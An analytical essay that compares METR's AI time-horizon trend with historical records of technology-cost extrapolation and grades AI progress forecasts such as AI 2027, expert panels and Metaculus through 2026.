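In spring 2026, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as "at least 16 hours" and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June it published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust.

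The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that this was true only at the arbitrary 50% success level, and that requiring 80% or 95% success on the same tasks would still leave plenty of room for improvement. He added that a 50% success rate has little to do with reliability, and he regards unreliability as the main problem with these systems.

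He is right that the 80% horizon can extend the series. In METR's original data it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so it may still be measurable when a model's 50% horizon is too long to measure. AISI used METR's 80% figures when it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months in May 2026. If both horizons grow at the same rate, the stricter standard only delays the trend. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculated that tasks a model could do half the time would be possible 80% of the time two doublings later. That delay was 14 months at the pace of early 2025, and is about 7 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months. METR's data are too sparse to measure 95% horizons with any confidence, so nobody knows whether these grow as fast.

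Leaving out unreliable measurements can also bias the fitted trend downwards. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, extends METR's trend to horizons of a week, a month and a year. Following METR's own rule, it omits any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. The rule is sensible for individual models, but it removes only high values. If two models come out in the same month with measured horizons of 10 and 20 hours, only the first enters the fit, and the line bends downwards even if progress has not slowed. The paper's uncertainty bands don't account for this bias or for the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks. They show only how the forecast varies with the choice of models.

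Other suites are also running out of tasks that models can't solve. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which models must answer without writing out their reasoning first, which gives much shorter horizons than METR's. The researchers behind the test had predicted from data up to April 2026 that this horizon would probably pass 7 minutes by 2028. A few months later, they estimated GPT-6 Astra's horizon at 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is uncertain because Astra solved so much of the suite, and their full range was 8 minutes to 1 hour, or about three doublings.

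METR responded by adding longer tasks, so the November update extends the series beyond the old limit. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless say in the update's title that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The human times for the new tasks are estimates, and any error in them changes the calculated growth rate. From 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours for Astra in September, the horizon doubled about every four months. The doubling time over that period would be more than nine months if the week-long tasks really take people half as long as METR estimates, and about two and a half months if they take twice as long.

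## How trend extrapolation has fared for other technologies

METR's series covers only about seven years, too few to test how well such trends forecast. Records for other technologies go back much further, so researchers can, for example, forecast 1980 using only the data available in 1970 and compare the forecast with what happened. This method is called hindcasting.

### Forecasting the past

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran the first large test. They collected 10 to 39 years of data on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, and measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. They compared six formulas from earlier research. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aeroplane production, in which cost falls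 by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Its extra parameters let it fit the noise in the past data. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's horizons has the same weakness.

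Errors in forecast costs grew steadily with the number of years ahead. The square root of the error in the logarithm of cost rose by about 0.025 for each additional year. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. They expected an error of a factor of two in either direction for 2020 and about five for 2030.

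The two laws performed similarly because production of most technologies also grew exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 7% a year, so both laws give the same forecast. Their forecasts differ only when the growth rate of production changes. Few series in the database included such a change, so the test could not show whether time or production drives costs down.

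Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested only Moore's law and looked more closely at the size of the errors. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each possible starting year, they estimated the trend from the five most recent yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with time roughly as their theory predicted. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

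Many of those 6,391 forecasts overlap, so they contain much less information than the same number of independent forecasts would. Long series also contribute far more forecasts than short ones. The 79-year series for American milk alone supplies 1,270, a fifth of the total. Farmer and Lafond found that the broad result held when they gave every technology equal weight.

They also made a real forecast of solar module prices. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the price had been falling by about 10% a year. Continuing that trend gives about $0.34 for 2023, in 2020 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the typical cost in 2023 at $0.26. The forecast was about 30% too high, well within its standard error of roughly a factor of two.

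Later tests mostly agree, but few are independent. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues tested 51 technologies, mostly from the same database, and again found Wright's law only slightly better than Moore's. A review, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), describes two other tests. Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and the counts up to 2018 all fell within their prediction intervals. In the other, researchers compared expert judgement with Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. Costs fell faster than every method predicted.

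### How errors grow with the length of a forecast

Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount μ, the trend, plus a random shock with variance K². Share prices are also commonly modeled as random walks. The forecaster doesn't know μ and has to estimate it, so forecast errors come from both the estimate and future shocks.

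The estimate of the trend may be wrong. Averaging m yearly changes gives an estimate of μ with variance K²/m. A forecast τ years ahead multiplies the estimated trend by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², giving τ²K²/m. New shocks also arrive during the τ years of the forecast and add τK². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

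The table shows the result for seven years of data.

| Forecast | From new shocks (τ) | From the estimated trend (τ²/7) | Total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years ahead | 2 | 0.57 | 2.57 | 1.6 × K |
| 7 years ahead | 7 | 7 | 14 | 3.7 × K |

In two-year forecasts, most of the error comes from new shocks. At seven years, uncertainty about the trend contributes just as much error as new shocks do, and in longer forecasts it accounts for most of it.

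If a time horizon doubles three times a year on average and K equals one doubling, the formula gives six doublings after two years, plus or minus 1.6, and 21 after seven years, plus or minus 3.7. After seven years, the horizon could easily be 13 times longer or shorter than forecast. But because the horizon doubles so quickly, an error of 3.7 doublings would shift the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by only about 15 months.

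This result depends on the strong assumptions that the average growth rate and the size of the shocks stay the same, that the shocks are independent and follow a bell curve, and that each shock has a permanent effect. In Farmer and Lafond's data, good years tended to follow good years, and squared errors were about twice as large as expected under the simple model, so typical errors were about 1.4 times as large. K is also uncertain because forecasters estimate it from the same few years. With m = 7, this raises the expected squared error, relative to the estimated K², by another 50%.

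K may also be higher than one doubling. Technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond fitted a line to this relationship. Extending that line to a trend of three doublings a year, far beyond their data, gives a K of about 2.3 doublings.

A constant growth rate is the most doubtful assumption for AI, because METR's doubling time appears to have changed in 2024. A forecaster who uses only the period since then has about two and a half years of data. The error variance of a seven-year forecast then rises from 14 to 26.6 times the variance of one year's random variation, and almost three quarters of it comes from uncertainty about the trend.

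METR's fitted line also treats shocks differently from a random walk. In a random walk, a lucky year raises the forecast for every later year, whereas a regression line treats it as a temporary deviation. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better cost forecasts on average. The choice is harder for METR's data because a real breakthrough should have a lasting effect on later models, but an error in measuring one model's horizon should not.

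### Trends that outlasted predictions of their end

Solar power is a common example of experts calling the end of a trend too early. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces researcher Auke Hoekstra's chart of solar forecasts from the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. In edition after edition, the agency expected the solar capacity added each year to level off, but annual additions kept growing.

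Extrapolation has also failed for solar deployment. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades and total energy use by 2.6%. If both trends continued, solar would reach 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency in which solar supplied 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2024, solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and a smaller share of its energy, since electricity is well under half of energy use. The extrapolation was much too high, though the agency's scenario now looks much too low. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

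Solar deployment also has a calculable ceiling. Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. If costs depend on production, as in Wright's law, they will then fall more slowly too. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast a median solar cost in 2050 of $8 per megawatt-hour if costs depend on time, and $12–15 if they depend on production.

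Moore's original law, about the number of components on a chip, has lasted much longer than many engineers expected. Better light sources and lenses made it possible to print circuits with details far smaller than a micrometre, which some had thought was the limit for printing with light. The industry also helped make the law come true. *The real cost of sequencing* notes that chip companies used it to plan their research, and that the cost of a chip factory doubled about every four years.

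Moore's law survived partly because people allowed its rate to change. In 1965 Moore expected a doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Extending the original rate from 1965 to 2025 gives 60 doublings, whereas the revised law gives 35. The original forecast would have been too high by a factor of about 33 million, even though exponential growth continued.

### Trends that stopped

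Exponential growth can end abruptly, as it did for processor clock speeds. Intel's Pentium ran at 60 megahertz in 1993 and its Pentium 4 at 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, a doubling about every two years. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 gigahertz, when at the old pace it would have exceeded 3,000 gigahertz.

Chipmakers used to lower the voltage as transistors shrank, which let processors run faster without overheating. By the mid-2000s they could not lower it much further, so extra speed meant extra heat. Transistor counts kept growing, and manufacturers used the additional transistors to put several processor cores on each chip. In 2004, processor speed and transistor counts had both grown regularly for decades, so telling which trend would continue required knowledge of the physics.

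Airspeed records stopped rising because nobody had enough reason to pay for a faster jet. They had risen through several generations of engines, from propellers to jets, until the American spy plane SR-71 reached about 3,500 km/h in 1976, a record that still stands. Higher speeds were physically possible, since the rocket-powered X-15 had flown twice as fast in 1967.

Wind power shows how a fall in cost can slow because one part of the cost doesn't fall. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of building a wind farm into turbines, which have become about 4% cheaper every year since 1980, and everything else, such as installation and permits, which has not become cheaper. Suppose each part costs $50 at first. The total initially falls by 2% a year, but after 34 years it is about $62 and falls by only 0.8% a year, and it can never go below $50. For electricity from wind, they estimate a floor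 of about $35 per megawatt-hour, which someone who extrapolated only the total cost would miss.

### How successive technologies keep a total rising

A long exponential trend can come from a series of technologies that each level off. *The real cost of sequencing* explains Moore's law and the growth of hard-drive capacity this way. In the table, technology A levels off at 10 units, B at 100 and C at 1,000. Each follows an S-curve, with inflection points ten years apart.

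| Year | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 2.5 | 62 |
| 15 | 10 | 95 | 47 | 153 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 500 | 610 |
| 25 | 10 | 100 | 953 | 1,063 |
| 30 | 10 | 100 | 998 | 1,108 |

For the first 20 years the total grows about tenfold per decade, although A has almost stopped improving by year 5 and B by year 15. A sceptic who studied A closely in year 5 would correctly conclude that it had little room left to improve, but would be wrong to expect the same of the total. No technology D takes over after year 20, so growth soon stops.

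Growth remains exponential in this example because each new technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last. If B and C had also levelled off at 10, the total would have risen in a straight line.

Companies have a reason to look for a successor when an old method stops producing gains, so new technologies don't arrive purely by luck. But neither their timing nor the size of the improvement they bring is guaranteed. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) cites an earlier study by Sood and Tellis of 14 technologies, whose performance rose in steps with long periods of little improvement between them. A forecaster who started during a step would have expected much faster progress than one who started on a plateau.

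### Straight lines in productivity

Economists usually assume that productivity grows exponentially. Thomas Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) challenges this by studying total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the amount of labour and capital. It finds that a straight line fits US total factor productivity since the Second World War better than an exponential does, and predicts it more accurately beyond a few years ahead. In Philippon's view, new ideas add to the stock of knowledge instead of multiplying it.

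This would explain part of the slowdown in productivity growth that has puzzled economists. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 1.5 every year, its growth rate falls from 1.5% to 1% over 33 years, even though the yearly gain stays the same.

One reply is that slow exponential growth looks almost straight for decades. If productivity starts at 100, growth of 1.5% a year takes it to 135 after 20 years, while adding 1.5 points a year takes it to 130. Errors in measuring productivity could hide much of that gap. After 70 years the figures are 284 and 205, so the postwar data are better for telling the two patterns apart, but they cover only one period of that length.

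Another reply is that the straight line doesn't last. In longer series, Philippon finds breaks after which the yearly gain is larger, including one in the United States around 1930. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look exponential over centuries. So the disagreement is partly about whether to expect another break, and fitting a straight line to the period since the last break can't settle that.

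METR's time horizon grows too fast for linear and exponential growth to be confused. But Philippon's result does suggest caution about inferring the growth of one measure from that of another, because transistor counts grew exponentially throughout the period in which he found that productivity grew linearly.

### Should an unexplained trend last as long as it already has?

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts that the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand its causes. For a trend that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it already has. For example, a visitor who knows only that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago should expect the next eruption much sooner than a visitor who knows only that it last erupted 100,000 years ago.

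Behind this is the assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. If a trend has lasted seven years and will end within two more, at least 7/9 of its life is already over. At a random moment, the chance of being that far through is 2/9:

chance of ending within two years = 1 − 7/9 = 22%

A trend that has lasted t years has a t ÷ (t + s) chance of lasting at least another s years. The chance is one half when s = t, so the median remaining life equals the trend's current age. Alexander dates the current AI trend from 2019, which gives it a median remaining life of seven years.

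The average remaining life is infinite, not the seven years Alexander says we should expect "on average", because a trend has a small chance of lasting enormously long. If we count every trend that outlasts another century as ending after exactly 100 years, the average is 19 years. With a cutoff of 1,000 years it is 35, and it keeps growing as the cutoff rises.

The formula above is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. An exponent of 2 replaces 7/9 with (7/9)² and makes the average remaining life exactly seven years. The median is then only 2.9 years, and the chance of ending within two years rises to 40%. Alexander says he doesn't know what assuming a Pareto distribution means in the case of AI, and the trend itself doesn't determine the exponent.

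The starting date matters at least as much. All the rows below use Alexander's version of the rule, as of 2026.

| Start of the trend | Chance of ending within 2 years | Median remaining life | Chance of lasting 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012: neural networks win a major image-recognition contest | 13% | 14 years | 58% |
| 2017: researchers introduce the transformer, the design behind most language models | 18% | 9 years | 47% |
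| 2019: Alexander's date | 22% | 7 years | 41% |
| 2024: METR's doubling time becomes shorter | 50% | 2 years | 17% |

Alexander calls his choice of 2019 as the starting date somewhat arbitrary. He says that the count should start when the trend last changed shape, which points to a later date. If the doubling time changed in 2024, the rule gives an even chance that it will change again by 2028. That change could also be an acceleration, since the rule only predicts when a trend will change.

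People also don't usually encounter trends at random moments. They start to argue about a trend when it has become impressive or when its causes seem to be running out, and either could make its end more likely than the rule suggests. And forecasters aren't completely ignorant about AI, since they know roughly how much money and electricity the next few years of growth would require, as Alexander acknowledges.

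Alexander uses Lindy's law mainly to shift the burden of proof. He argues that anyone who says AI will not reach some alarming level should either offer a model of AI progress or explain why they reject the law. This is a fair answer to people who only repeat that every exponential ends. But by the same law, a forecast that depends on the trend continuing for another seven years has only a 50% chance of being right, even with Alexander's starting date.

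His examples are also all cases where someone predicted the end of a trend too early. Besides solar power and the S-curve for METR's data, he cites the United Nations, which repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would flatten out. Examples of the opposite mistake, expecting a trend to continue for too long, could include processor speeds and world population, whose growth rate peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%.

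### Why these records may mislead about AI

The databases over-represent successful technologies. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. That suited a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster does not know in advance which technologies will keep improving. Technologies that failed early are also unlikely to have decades of published prices. Lafond and colleagues say their sample is not representative, because it comes from cost curves that earlier researchers had chosen to publish.

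Many of the series also end at a time that favors extrapolation. A large share of them describe chemicals and come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Oil prices quadrupled soon afterwards, which raised the cost of making plastics and other products from oil. Forecasts for these products were therefore never tested against one of the largest shocks in the industry's history.

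Most of the evidence is about falling costs, not new capabilities. Solar modules became cheaper while doing the same job, whereas METR measures whether models can do longer tasks. The closest AI equivalent to the price of solar modules would be the price of a fixed level of performance. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reports research by Magee and colleagues that found exponential improvement in 28 fields, using 71 measures of performance. Performance is closer to capability than cost is, but fitting an exponential to past data is an easier test than forecasting with one.

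M'Hamdi and Jeong tested forecasts of capabilities using 1.74 million records of electronic components. For properties such as memory speed, they looked for years in which the best products improved by more than 26%. Of 63 episodes of such rapid progress, 49 lasted only one year. In three-year periods that began with a jump, 79% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale came in the first year, though selecting periods this way raises that figure.

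They then tried to predict in which years the best products would jump again on each of 204 properties. Forecasts based on each property's own history were overconfident, and adding 20 indicators of products and competition made them worse. Progress can come in unpredictable jumps and still have a stable average over decades, so this result is consistent with the success of Moore's law in the cost data. But such jumps make forecasting capabilities a few years ahead riskier than it appears from the cost data.

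AI is also improving faster than any technology in these databases. The fastest in Farmer and Lafond's sample was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months, whereas METR's time horizon has recently doubled in less than four. We therefore can't use the 53 technologies to test whether a trend that fast can last.

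## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Forecasts of AI have a much shorter record than forecasts of solar prices or transistor counts, but we can now check several detailed ones from 2025.

### The seven-month trend, one year on

When METR published its 207-day doubling time in March 2025, the best model it had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of about one hour. Anthropic had released that model on 24 February 2025, and it released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. A forecaster who simply continued the trend would have expected Opus 4.6 to have a horizon of:

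1 hour × 2^(346/207) = 3.2 hours

METR's estimate was about 12 hours, nearly four times as long. Even the low end of its range, 5 hours, was above the forecast.

Both the forecast and the measured horizon are uncertain. METR measured Opus 4.6 on its enlarged task suite, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If it raised Opus 4.6's by as much, the original suite would have given 7.7 hours, with a low end of 3.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was also uncertain, perhaps by a factor of two, and starting from two hours would have doubled the forecast. Measurement error could therefore explain this one miss, but by September 2026 that explanation was much harder to defend. For GPT-6 Astra, the trend gives about 6 hours, or 13 from the higher starting point, while METR estimated about 40.

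The forecast's main error was its doubling time, which was more than twice the actual one. Growth from 1 hour to 12 in 346 days means one doubling every 97 days (149 days with the low end of METR's range, 57 with the high end). An exponential still describes the year well, since steady doubling every 97 days would have reached about three hours in August 2025, roughly what METR measured for GPT-5 that month.

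METR's own paper contained a better forecast. Its doubling time for models from 2024 onwards was 143 days, which gives a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6, just inside METR's range. Evidence for the faster rate came within weeks, when Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures* (April 2025) that OpenAI's newest models fit the faster curve he and his colleagues had predicted a few days earlier.

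A miss of this size, 1.9 doublings, should not have been a great surprise. In Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model, it equals about 1.8 standard errors for a one-year forecast if a typical yearly shock is one doubling.

### The curve behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explain the reasoning behind the scenario's early stages in *Timelines Forecast*. They estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. They assumed that no catastrophe, government action or supply problem would slow development.

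One method Lifland and Jurkovic used to forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder was to extrapolate METR's 80% time horizon, which was about 15 minutes in early 2025. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Each put a probability of roughly 40% on exponential growth and 40% on superexponential growth, then shortened the resulting timeline to allow for AI speeding up research.

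The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In the table, the first doubling takes four months. On the superexponential curve, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| 80% horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of work | 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| Ten years of work | 16 | 65 months | 33 months |

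The two thresholds are 25 months apart on the exponential curve but only 7 months apart on the superexponential one. The superexponential curve is infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 seconds. Choosing it therefore determines most of the answer before anyone looks at data on AI models.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, made this a central criticism of the forecast in 2025. "Superexponential" describes infinitely many curves, and METR's data were not enough to determine which one was right. In titotal's example, two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted the past closely, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal also objected that every simulation started from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's estimate had wide error bars, and that Lifland and Jurkovic used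 the recent doubling time instead of estimating the long-run one. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it was published, disagreed with much of it, and promised several changes.

titotal was right that the data could not determine the curve. But the advice to use the long-run doubling time would have led to the forecast of 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6. On the 80% horizon, the two approaches missed in opposite directions. *AI 2027*'s curve reached four hours by the end of 2025, while METR's long-run trend gave only about one hour for April 2026. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the best models reached three hours that April.

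### How the scenario's authors graded it

The AI Futures Project has since graded *AI 2027* by comparing the pace of real events with the scenario's. If something takes 16 months instead of the scenario's 12, events are moving at 75% of the scenario's pace. The project's grade for 2025 was about 65%. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the grade to 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, took 75% as his central figure. AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027 at that pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

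The averages combine very different results. In the grading for 2025, the speed-up that AI gave to AI research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted, while revenue was at 80%. Revenue later overtook the forecast. Todd notes that *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up well. The section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and prioritize acquiring computing power for them, but the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found no sign of either. AI was also less prominent in the chosen opinion survey than the scenario had predicted, which the update calls the scenario's biggest error.

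The people who wrote the scenario also graded it, and they changed the measures between gradings. In August they dropped the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power, and lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers when the scenario began. The rise from 65% to about 75% may partly reflect these changes. The scenario was also roughly what they thought was the single most likely course of events, not any author's median forecast, so an author whose median was later could have expected reality to lag behind it.

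### Revised forecasts from the same group

The group's probability forecasts have moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model did, in large part because the group expected less help from AI before that point. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the *AI 2027* research, notes that the scenario's forecasters drifted towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, but that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back towards earlier dates in early 2026.

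The December model was still sensitive to the shape of the curve. One reader reported that its forecast date for full automation of coding moved to 2042 when he set the time horizon to grow exponentially with effective training compute, with no doubling easier than the last.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier again in April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They define an "automated coder" as an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival went from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. He based the second change on his judgement of how impressive Opus 4.6 was.

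By August, the group preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity they double is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. That gives:

5 months × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 21 months

This puts the automated coder in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, the same formula gives 15 months. Kokotajlo found it striking that extrapolations from uplift, revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date. But he had guessed the parameters for all three, and the update says its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

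Their overall forecasts differed more than those three methods did. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

METR's report on Anthropic undermined these forecasts within three months. If Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI caused about 80% of the increase, AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit that even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. On their reading, AI's contribution was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although overall progress had been slower than the scenario predicted.

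Their new forecasts concern a more advanced system, a "superhuman AI researcher". A company with this system would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI, even if those humans were the best in the world. All the authors now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Different methods give these dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
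| Straight-line growth in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use the same METR report or Anthropic's own figures. The February date also comes from the model that had just produced the 4% error. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a more modest speed-up in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

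*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would have been 1.24 times as fast with no increase in help from AI. Anthropic would have had a good reason to provide the extra compute, since more productive researchers can make better use of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In his coverage of the METR report, he points out that others had also expected less, including Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had studied the question closely and had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

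### Panels of experts and superforecasters

Surveys mostly underestimated progress by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of AI experts, about 1,400 members of the public, and 60 superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

Todd joined in August 2025 and later compared several of the panel's forecasts with events:

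| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most panelists) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panelists) | 5.7% |

The horizon forecast was short-range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a spring 2026 survey round that included a question on METR's time horizon. If the three-hour forecast comes from that round, models were reaching that level at about the time the panelists answered.

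Forecasts were further off for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The test was part of the fourth round, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers. Todd forecast a best score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast for experts, superforecasters and the public. He says AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025. The Institute puts the score at 33%, which still exceeds his forecast a year early.

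On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd expected the best score to be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often made forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, whereas a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of a correct answer.

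An older tournament shows the same bias. In 2022, as Hadshar recounts, the Forecasting Research Institute assembled 169 forecasters, about half superforecasters and half experts, who debated their predictions over four months. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the Institute's posts.

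AI researchers did no better on mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet fully checked the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

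Forecasts of general AI have not followed the benchmarks closely. In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, put the "first general AI system" in 2031. By July 2026, with about 1,900 people forecasting, the median had moved to October 2032. Meanwhile, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from 40 minutes to at least 16 hours. Metaculus forecasters may have been slow to react, but their question also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, and improvements in AI programming ability do little to bring that closer.

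### Comparing the methods

The measure the AI Futures Project used to grade its scenario can also be used to grade other forecasts. A figure above 1 means progress was faster than forecast.

| Forecast | What it covers | Actual pace ÷ forecast pace |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 207-day trend | 50% horizon, February 2025 to February 2026 | 2.1 |
| METR's 143-day trend | same | 1.5 |
| *AI 2027* | average of many measures, up to August 2026 | 0.7–0.9 |
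| Todd's panel forecast | FrontierMath, August 2025 to September 2026 | about 4 |

The scenario did best in this comparison, followed by extrapolation and then expert judgement. But the rows are not equally good evidence. Todd's covers a single question about a test on which scores rose sharply, while the figure for *AI 2027* averages over errors in both directions. Naam, who compares the scenario with workplace data, thinks it predicted much faster progress than has occurred.

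The outcomes are not independent either. Time horizons, programming scores, mathematics scores and revenue all rose partly because the same few companies found better ways to train the same models. If n forecast errors all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they contain only as much information about a method's average error as this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten forecast errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.8 provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent errors. The many benchmark results that exceeded experts' forecasts may therefore reflect little more than one surprise, the acceleration since 2024.

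Whether a forecast was right can also depend on how its terms are defined. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of only 4. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 20 equals more than 17 months of progress, so a forecast that AI would do month-long projects by a certain date could be right for easily checked software projects and over a year too early for projects like those in METR's suite.

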